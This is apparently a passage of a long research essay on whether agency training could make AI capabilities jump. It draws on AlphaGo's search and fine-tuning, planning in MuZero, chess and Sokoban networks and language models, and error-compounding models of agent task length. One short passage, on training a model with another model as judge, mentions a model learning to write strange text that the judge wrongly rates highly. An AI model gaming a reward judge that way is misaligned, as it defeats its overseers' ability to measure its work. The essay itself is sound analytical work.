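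The fine-tuned policy played better than the imitating policy, but the imitating policy made the search stronger. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The bonus in the formula is proportional to P, so a move given a probability of 0.001 gets a hundredth of the bonus of a move at 0.1. An overconfident policy can therefore keep the search from ever looking at some alternatives. A policy's speed also affects how well the search plays. A larger network that averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against AlphaGo's policy network when both played without search. Inside the search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long.

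### How much each part added

DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. All of them ran on a single machine with five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts, no neural networks | 1,457 |
| Imitating policy, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, no policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with imitating policy and value network, no rollouts | 2,177 |
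| Search with imitating policy and rollouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Full program | 2,890 |

Search without networks and a network without search were about equally strong, each at the level of a good amateur program. Combining them added about 900 Elo points over either alone. The combination used no reinforcement learning, because the policy network and the rollout policy were both trained by imitation.

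Fine-tuning contributed to the full program only indirectly, by producing the games that trained the value network. Adding that network raised the rating by 474 points, from 2,416 to 2,890. Fine-tuning accounts for at most that gain, because a value network trained on games by the imitating policy would also have helped, though less. Fine-tuning therefore added about 240 points without search and at most 474 with it, well below the 900 that search added.

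Search at the time of use is also the part of AlphaGo that agency training does not reproduce. DeepMind's engineers wrote a search program that used the rules of Go to compute the exact position each move would lead to, and that ran the network thousands of times per move. Agency training changes only the model's weights, so any comparison of possible futures has to happen inside the model, in the text it writes, or in a scaffold that someone builds separately.

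### AlphaGo Zero and training on search

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained its network to match the results of its own search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with random weights and no human games. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and the predicted result v. For each move in self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by this network. The share of simulations that tried each move gave a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favoured much better moves than p did.

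Training then moved the network towards the output of its own search by reducing

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result z. The sum in the middle gets smaller as the network's probabilities approach those of the search. The last term keeps the weights θ small, so the network is less likely to memorise its data.

For example, the network might give a move a 10% probability, while the search, having looked further ahead, spends 60% of its visits on it. Training raises the network's probability towards 60%. In the next round, the search starts with a better guess, spends less effort on poor moves and finds improvements further ahead, which become the next training target. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's own short account, reports that each round improves the system by only a small amount. Over three days and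 4.9 million games, these improvements took the program from random moves to a 100–0 victory over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it with and without search. The raw network, which played its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, while the full program had a rating of 5,185. That 2,130-point gap gives the raw network an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^5.325), or about one win in 211,000 games. The full program was certainly vastly stronger than its network alone, but no tournament could check odds this extreme, and ratings based largely on games between related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

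AlphaGo Zero's raw network had nevertheless learned a great deal from search. The 2015 program that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, using search and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Zero's network should win 37% of its games against that program without any search. The original imitation network, also without search, was rated 1,517. Some of this gain came from the newer network's larger size and better design rather than from the new training method. But it shows that training can give a policy much of the strength that an earlier system got from searching during the game.

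Imitating experts had given the original AlphaGo a useful start, but human examples turned out to be unnecessary. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It started out stronger and remained better at predicting human play, but the self-taught player, which trained on search results, overtook it within 24 hours.

### Does planning help more in training or in use?

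Go rewards exact calculation more than most tasks do, so planning may matter less elsewhere. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines this question by analyzing MuZero, a later DeepMind system. MuZero learns its own world model instead of relying on a programmer to supply the rules, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced it. The model predicts only what planning needs, such as the reward, the value of a position and the likely next action.

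Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board and three tasks that involve moving or balancing a simulated body. They scored performance on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when it computed its training targets, and otherwise didn't plan, reached a median of 46.7%. Using the full search to compute those targets raised the median to 68.5%. Using search only to choose actions during training, so that the system learned from better play, gave 66.7%. Using search for both purposes gave 90.3%, even though this version acted without any search after training.

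About four fifths of the gain from planning therefore came from its use in training. Search at the time of use added much in only two of the eight tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright). Giving the trained agents more search than they had trained with didn't generally help. With 625 simulations per action, median performance was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the normal setting, possibly because small errors in the learned model add up over many predicted steps. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, extra search still added only about 2 points.

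Planning only two steps ahead during training was also enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. But planning did not make up for a lack of experience. When agents met new mazes in the Pac-Man game, search with an exact simulator helped somewhat, but their scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained on such mazes.

These were single tasks with mostly predictable consequences, so the proportions may be different for an agent that repairs software. But in most of them, a policy trained with the help of planning did nearly as well when it was used without planning. This weakens one objection to the comparison with AlphaGo, that agency training can't achieve much because it adds no search at the time of use. Tree search gave the policy better behaviour to learn from in these tasks, and the results don't show what would do the same for a language model.

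### Exchanging training for search

If both training and search improve play, a developer can trade one for the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the AlphaGo Zero method to several games, to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. He saved 2,800 copies at various points in training and had them play each other.

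On the 9-by-9 board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much in play. After ten times as much training, an agent that had searched 64 positions could play equally well by searching about four. Jones had expected that much less computation in play would be enough to match the extra training. He thinks search helps because it has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network for every position that might come up.

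Aschenbrenner relied on this kind of exchange when he estimated that 10,000 times more thinking would match 1,000 times more pretraining for language models. At Jones's rate, it would match about 2,500 times more, which is the same order of magnitude. But Jones tested searches of 1 to 512 positions, and each trained network's strength levelled off as its search grew, so his data don't show that one network could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase, even in Hex.

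Jones also looked for a spike in strength at some level of computation, as might occur if a network hit on a key insight, and found none. The best available strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones's smooth trend comes from taking the best network at each level of computation. Within each training run, however, play was near-random at first, then improved steeply and levelled off.

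### Did AlphaGo break the trend in Go?

In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Its rating of 2,890 was 961 points above the best of them, Crazy Stone, a lead of about four amateur dans. That lead equals about four years of earlier progress if programs had been improving by one dan a year, or two years if they had been improving by two. Either would be a clear break from the trend, though well short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

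Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI capabilities to rise abruptly, takes AlphaGo as evidence for his view. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation relative to previous AI technology" and still broke the trend in performance. He says that having 19 of the 20 necessary insights does not give an AI 95% of the ability. Performance can therefore jump even though one can always list a new system's technical forerunners and make its development look gradual.

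The tournament between AlphaGo's versions partly supports his view. Tree search was already standard in Go programs, and researchers had already trained networks to imitate experts. Each alone had an Elo rating of about 1,500, and the two combined reached 2,416. A system can therefore improve sharply when its last part is added, if the parts make each other much more effective.

The economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to advance more evenly, can accept all of this. Issawiki paraphrases him as saying that Go resembles a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do well at many things. A single invention can transform one narrow task, whereas progress averaged over many tasks tends to be smooth. Whether this applies to agents depends largely on whether they fail at long tasks because they lack a few general skills, as the overhang argument assumes. If so, one improvement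 in training could raise performance on many tasks together, and the variety of tasks would do little to prevent a jump. If each kind of work instead has its own obstacles, Hanson's argument applies fully.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different general argument for gradual progress. When many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version first. A jump in computer Go would be consistent with this argument, because Go programs had little commercial value and few programmers worked on them. A large company could enter the field and make more progress in two years than hobbyists and small firms had made in several. By the same reasoning, agents for software work should improve more smoothly than Go programs did, because several rich companies are competing to sell them.

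An AI policy researcher who analysed the result before the match with Lee Sedol noted that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two building a rival program. He also doubted that AlphaGo should be compared with its competitors without adjusting for hardware. Silver and colleagues published figures that allow this adjustment. With two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181 on one GPU, 2,890 on eight and 3,168 on 280, so more hardware alone took the same program from amateur strength to above Fan Hui's rating of 2,908.

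Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors. The closest match in hardware was the version of AlphaGo with one GPU and 48 ordinary processors, which was rated only about 250 points higher despite having less time per move. On roughly equal hardware, then, AlphaGo's lead shrinks from four dans to about one. Hardware explains much less of AlphaGo's later improvement. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher than the version that beat Lee Sedol, even though it used four of Google's specialised AI chips and the earlier version used 48.

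Earlier forecasts give a mixed picture of how surprising the victory was. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought that beating a top professional was about ten years away. But in early 2015 Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on game-playing AI, predicted superhuman Go within five years. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted that computers would overtake people in four years, which was only about a year too early. His accuracy makes the method look slightly better than it was, because progress slowed after 2011 and an extrapolation made in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

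Other programs had also begun to improve again before DeepMind announced its result. The Facebook program combined a neural network with tree search and gained two or three dans in a few months. An experimental version of Zen, a leading commercial program, briefly reached 7 dan on the main online server, one rank above the standard version, reportedly helped by neural networks. Without AlphaGo, the ratings of Go programs would probably still have risen steeply in 2016, though not as far.

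Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, passing beginners before 1987 and reaching superhuman strength in 2017. That rules out a sudden jump across the whole range but not one near the top, and Grace doesn't say whether one occurred there.

AlphaGo's later ratings suggest that the break marked the start of a steeper trend. The version that played Fan Hui in October 2015 was rated 3,144, the March 2016 version 3,739, AlphaGo Master in January 2017 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 5,185. The rating rose by about 1,000 points a year over those two years, and each year's gain was about as large as AlphaGo's original single-machine lead over Crazy Stone. Forecasters who dismissed the first result as an outlier and returned to the old trend would have been much further off about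 the later versions than they had been about the first.

### What happened inside DeepMind

Issawiki asks whether AlphaGo's strength also jumped within DeepMind, how many designs DeepMind tried before it found one that worked, and how good the second-best design was. Steady progress inside the company could have looked like a jump to outsiders.

The public record shows only part of how AlphaGo improved. The project began around 2014. Late that year, four researchers who later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper released a network that imitated expert players and won 11% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 simulations per move. Less than a year later, DeepMind had an imitating network that could compete with a stronger Pachi, a fine-tuned network that won 85% of its games against Pachi at the original setting, and a full program that could beat a professional. DeepMind has published no month-by-month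 ratings for that period. The tournament between partial versions shows that programs of intermediate strength were possible, but DeepMind made those versions by removing parts from the finished system, so the results don't show how AlphaGo's strength grew during development.

Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaGo Zero's rating throughout its three-day training run and reported that learning progressed smoothly. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its knowledge grew unevenly, and it understood ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once, only late in the run. Its overall strength rose without a visible step, but so fast that someone who tested it only at the start and 48 hours later would have found a random player and then a superhuman one.

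## How does planning in language models differ from planning in AlphaGo?

AlphaGo got more of its strength from search than from fine-tuning, so an obvious way to make a language model plan is to put a search program around it. Two AI Alignment Forum users disagreed about whether this would work. They were commenting on *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (gwern, 2020), a post that linked to an OpenAI paper.

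Two people disagreed about how easily a text predictor could be turned into an agent. One thought it would be fairly easy, either by retraining the predictor or by building it into a tree search. This person reasoned that AlphaZero is a tree search plus a network that predicts who will win, so a tree search powered by some future "GPT-6" should also behave like an agent. The other expected such a system to understand language as well as a person does but still plan very badly.

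The sceptic pointed out that Go has a short list of legal moves at every turn. A system that plans in the real world must choose among actions that nobody has listed, and the options change as events unfold. A plan covering decades might involve millions of small steps. The search would therefore need a way to estimate whether a half-finished plan is likely to succeed, and building that estimator could be at least as hard as building the language model. The sceptic also suspected that people are biased on this question because everyone they know who speaks fluently can also plan, which makes it hard to imagine a system that does one without the other.

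Developers have since relied mostly on retraining. A typical agent follows one line of action, and if it compares alternatives at all, it does so in the text it writes before acting. The sceptic's points still help explain why nobody has simply copied AlphaZero's design.

### Rules, moves and rewards

| | AlphaGo and its successors | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete and exact | Mostly unwritten |
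| World model | A simulator, or in MuZero a learned model of one game | The model's own expectations, plus whatever it can try out |
| Possible actions | About 250 per turn in Go | Any text or command the model can write |
| Reward | A win or a loss in every game | A test for some tasks, somebody's judgement for others |
| New training data | Self-play, limited only by computing power | Human text, prepared tasks and the results of acting |

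AlphaGo can work out the exact position after any sequence of moves without playing them. An agent repairing the invoice program can do something close to this for only part of the job, by copying the program, trying an edit and running the tests. It can't send a customer two different emails and keep the better outcome. It has to predict the results of steps like that, and if its predictions are wrong, its search may settle on a plan that fails when carried out.

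A language model also has many more possible actions to choose from than AlphaGo. GPT-2 chose each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a 77-token message has about as many possible versions as there are possible games of Go. This count exaggerates the difficulty, because nearly all of those versions are gibberish and a language model gives them almost no probability, much as AlphaGo's policy network rules out most moves. A search could also treat a whole command or paragraph as one action. Judging the remaining actions is harder. AlphaGo's value network learned to judge positions from 30 million examples with known results, but no comparable collection of half-finished projects exists.

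### Where does the improvement come from?

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play without seeing a human game. One critic asked where the improvement would come from if a language model were trained in a similar way, using another language model's ratings.

The rules of Go define every possible game, so each game a program plays out in a simulator gives it new and correct information about Go. With more computing power, it can play out more games and get more of this information. MuZero plans with a learned model that may get a rule wrong, but it also plays real games, which expose the error.

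Training a language model on its own conclusions, by contrast, makes some of what it could already work out easier to reach, but adds no information about the world. Suppose the model needs 2,000 words of reasoning to trace the invoice error to the tax module, and after training it looks there first. It now works faster and may solve problems that it used to run out of time on. A second model acting as judge adds little, because it has no outside information either. The first model may even learn to write strange text that the judge wrongly rates highly.

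The critic added that methods of this kind had so far stopped helping after two or three rounds. Another participant replied that a limited gain could still be large. Models often recognise a good answer more easily than they produce one, and training can exploit this difference while it lasts. The critic answered that training removes the difference. Once a model has learned to produce only answers that it rates highly, its ratings no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its search used the exact rules of Go and kept finding better moves than the network proposed.

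The critic also suggested a way for a language model to get new information. The model could lay out a long argument, find the uncertain premise that most affects the conclusion, and ask a person about it. After training on the answer and its implications, the model would start its next argument from a better position. An experiment could also supply the answer, such as a clinical trial when the argument depends on whether a drug improves survival.

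The difference from Go is smaller in mathematics and programming, because a program can check answers independently of the model. If a model makes a thousand attempts and the checker finds three that work, the developer has three new correct examples. More computing power then produces more correct data, as in Go.

Self-play still has an advantage over such training. Every decisive game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo always had some successful play to learn from, and its opponent improved along with it. A repair task can be so hard that every attempt fails. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64, and if all of them fail, a reward for passing the tests gives it nothing to learn from. Developers therefore have to keep finding tasks that the model can solve sometimes but not every time. They also have to write good tests, since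 a program can pass every test and still get an invoice wrong in a case the tests don't cover.

If the critic is right, a steep rise like AlphaGo's is most likely in work that a program can check, and it would continue only while there are suitable tasks to train on. In work that people must judge, agency training can still bring out unused ability, but it needs an outside source of information to go much further.

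### Networks that look ahead without a search program

A network may also plan internally, before it outputs a move or a token. Researchers have looked for such planning mainly in networks that play games, because the right plan is easy to identify in a game.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. They examined its policy network without the tree search, so the network processed each position only once. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, which makes sense only to a player who has seen that, after a pawn captures the knight, White's rook can deliver checkmate on h4.

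Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They then copied the activations for a single square from the second run into the first. If the network's choice of move depended on information stored at that square, copying them should disrupt that choice.

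Swapping the square where the player's following move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Swapping the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. The network was therefore using information about a move it had not yet made.

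Jenner and colleagues also found that one of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, often carried this information from the later move's destination back to the first move's. Setting just that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. It identified the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they used a copy of the network with random weights.

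These experiments show that the network looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions, but not that it compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025) studied the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers alternative sequences of moves, although how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

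Leela's developers trained its network to match the results of tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero's developers did, so its weights may have come to encode some of that search. Agency training usually provides no search results to match. A closer parallel to it is an agent that learned from reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

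*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent built without a search program or a separate world model. The agent had to push four boxes onto targets on an 8-by-8 board. For every square, the researchers trained probes to predict from the agent's activations whether it would later step there, whether it would push a box away from there, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and it sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked.

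To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route for either the agent or a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then changed its activations to represent a plan that avoided the short route and started along the long one. For the agent's own path, it took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they changed. For the box's path, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in only 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box's.

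When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the plan they could read from its activations became steadily more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at around the time its internal plans took shape. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce something like search without anyone designing it. But Sokoban has exact rules, and this network's layout mirrors the board, which probably makes planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

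Evidence from inside language models covers much shorter plans. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed a rhyme. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that only improvised would start looking for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a particular concept.)

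Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended with "jaguar", which fits the meaning but doesn't rhyme. The researchers also inserted a planned word of their own for 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line that ended with it. The model often rebuilt the whole line to end with that word, so the planned word influenced the words before it too.

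This shows that a model trained to predict one token at a time can choose a later word in advance and write towards it. But that word was less than ten words away, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may sometimes write without planning a word ahead.

A network can also find the right plan and then choose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the Leela network would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles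 end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead was working normally. The winning moves were mostly sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network chose quiet moves instead. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's second output, which predicts who will win, rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the chosen move. When the researchers shifted the network's activations away from its preference for safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

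This is one of the clearest examples of what the overhang argument requires, an ability that a network has but does not show in its behaviour. It also shows why releasing such an ability may bring a smaller gain than it first seems. Caution is usually sensible in chess, so an adjustment that leads the network to play sacrifices it would otherwise reject could make it lose other games. Researchers selected the puzzles because the network had failed them, so the adjusted network's success rate on them does not measure how much stronger it would be in ordinary play.

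### The same model with two kinds of search

The closest direct comparison with AlphaGo is *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), in which Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a language model to play chess and three other board games, then gave it two forms of search. In external search, a program calls the model repeatedly, as in AlphaGo. In internal search, the model writes out the whole search as text in a single answer.

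The model has 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the same design as Google's Gemini models, but the researchers trained it from scratch on text records of games. Given a position and a move, it writes the resulting position. It also lists the legal moves and estimates the player's chance of winning after each. A single model therefore serves as world model, policy and position evaluator. It learned from estimates made by game engines, which for chess meant Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

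The model reached a chess rating of 2,923 without search. Almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of its games had appeared in its training data, so it could not have been playing from memory.

For external search, the researchers used a tree search like AlphaZero's, but the language model supplied the rules. The search avoided any branch where the model wrote something the program couldn't read. With 100 simulations per move, the model's rating rose by 65 points to 2,988. With 2,000, it reached 3,209, a gain of 286 points over no search, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the same model without search. Between those settings, each doubling of the number of simulations added about 50 points. The ratings are approximate because the scale comes from fast games, and the model with search was too slow to play at that speed.

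Search added more in Connect Four than in chess, with 100 simulations raising the rating by 244 points. AlphaGo gained even more from search, about 900 points, though points from different games and tournaments are not strictly comparable. The gain in chess was probably smaller partly because Stockfish searches before it evaluates a position, so the language model had already learned from the results of much search during training.

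Schultz and colleagues trained the model to search internally by fine-tuning it on written-out search trees. Each tree listed promising moves, the replies to them and evaluations of the resulting positions, then carried the results back to the starting position. After this training, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when it could write a larger one. In one position, its first choice was a queen move that didn't win, but after writing out what would follow from its three best candidates, it switched to the only winning move.

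Internal search matters more for agency training because it puts planning into the model's weights and its written reasoning. The fine-tuning used only about a tenth as much text as the training before it, which fits the premise that a knowledgeable model needs little extra training to gain planning skills. Performance improved steadily, not suddenly, as searches got longer, but the researchers didn't test whether the skill appeared abruptly during fine-tuning.

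The experiment depended on two things that open-ended tasks lack. Stockfish could label any position, and the model learned the rules of chess well enough to predict the next position almost perfectly, even on random boards that never occur in real games. Schultz and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to design a good value function for general conversation. The sceptic on the forum described the same missing estimator in 2020.

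### Planning problems with the names changed

Formal planning problems lie between board games and real work. They have exact rules, but a language model has to plan from rules given in its instructions, without training on millions of labelled positions. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, an agent moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. A program then checks whether every step is legal and the plan reaches the goal.

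*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez et al., 2023), a collection of tests for language models, includes a set of block-stacking problems called Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of them. *PlanBench* also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same logic but replaces the normal words with unrelated ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, but a language model can no longer rely on what it has read about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of the renamed problems, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from familiar patterns. Misleading names would slow people down too, so a lower score on the renamed version doesn't by itself prove that a model can't plan.

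OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was among the first models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on Blocksworld problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 98% of the ordinary problems, where other models had already passed 60%, and 53% of the renamed ones, where no earlier language model had reached 5%. The jump on the renamed problems fits the idea that fine-tuning can suddenly bring out planning ability, but o1-preview also used far more computation per problem than its predecessors. It still solved only about a quarter of the Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps.

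Those scores are out of date. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp) compared three newer models with LAMA, a well-established planning program, on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA did. All three models did worse when the researchers obscured the names in the problems, but the drop was smaller than earlier tests had found for older models. So by 2025, the best language models depended less on familiar wording and more on the rules they were given. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its results are better read as a minimum for current models than as an estimate of their ability.

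## Can steady progress on single steps look like a jump on long tasks?

OpenAI's o1-preview did far worse on long block-stacking problems than on short ones. Some decline with length is unavoidable, because a longer plan gives a model more chances to make a mistake. For the same reason, a small improvement on single steps can turn a long task that a model nearly always fails into one it usually completes, and someone who watches only the long task may take this for a jump.

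### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task. The model then succeeds with probability

p^n

Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps that the model completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 200-step task |
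|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 2% |
| 99% | 69 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 99.75% | 277 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 82% |

When errors are rare, the length of task a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it raises the length from 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and argues that shrinking gains on short tests can hide exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete.

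The last column of the table shows how steady progress can look sudden. Three halvings of the error rate raise success on the 200-step task from 2% to 61%, which takes one year if the error rate halves every four months. A company that tried the model in January would see it fail this task almost every time, but by the next January it would succeed more often than not. The length of task the model can handle has still doubled every four months, so the model is exactly on trend on METR's time horizon. By the working standard of a year's lead, no jump has occurred. For agency training to produce a jump, it would have to cut the error rate much faster than earlier progress did.

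The formula also treats every step as equally important. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this for written text, citing a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens were key. If only about 9% of an agent's actions were key, and errors in the rest did no harm, the agent could complete tasks about 11 times as long at the same accuracy. Halving the error rate would still double that length, so the argument about jumps would not change.

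### Learning to repair errors

Real agents can undo some of their mistakes. Suppose a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ruins the task only if the model makes an error and fails to repair it, so the effective chance of getting through a step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999. The model still makes an error about once every hundred steps, but the number of steps it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693. It can handle tasks ten times as long without knowing more, planning better or making fewer mistakes. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, which would count as a jump whether the trend doubles every four months, putting the model 13 months ahead, or every seven, putting it 23 months ahead.

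This is the clearest way a small trained habit could produce a large measured jump. In the invoice repair, the habit might be to run the tests after every edit and undo any edit that breaks something. A model that can write the code already has most of the knowledge this requires, and the habit is useful at every step of almost any programming task. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks would tend to strengthen it. The change would barely show on short tasks, since success on a five-step task would rise only from 95% to 99.5%.

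How much a model gains from better error repair depends on how many errors it already repaired. Going from repairing none to repairing nine in ten lets it complete tasks ten times as long, but going from eight in ten to nine in ten only doubles the length. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, o1 already adapted to its mistakes better than GPT-4, so the trend up to early 2025 probably included part of this gain. Some errors can't be repaired, such as an email sent to the wrong customer or a wrong total that no test covers. If one error in twenty is of this kind, repairing all the others would lengthen the tasks a model can complete at most twentyfold.

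Models' ability to repair their own errors can also make steady progress look like acceleration, even when progress is measured by time horizon. Suppose each new model repairs ten percentage points more of its errors than the last. Going from no repairs to 10% lengthens the tasks a model can complete by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles their length.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

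All of these numbers assume that each step is as risky as the one before. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, looked for this pattern in METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of human length t is then

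2^(−t/h)

where h, the 50% time horizon, acts as a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord found that this curve fitted about as well as METR's, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. Under this curve, the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a two-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio nearer a fifth, so success fell somewhat more gradually with task length than Ord's curve predicts.

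Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The repair formula weakens that inference, because an agent that repairs nine errors in ten also fails at a constant rate, just a lower one. We therefore can't tell from the curve's shape alone how many of its errors an agent repairs.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on another researcher's re-analysis, which used the curve

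exp(−(t/s)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task continues if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates at every point in a task, but k had changed little over the years. Ord therefore still sees an important gap between how people and agents cope with long tasks.

However, an agent's failure rate across a set of tasks can seem to fall as it works, even if the rate is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that would imply about 1% success on eight-hour tasks. Instead the agent succeeds on 25%, and nearly all of those are easy tasks.

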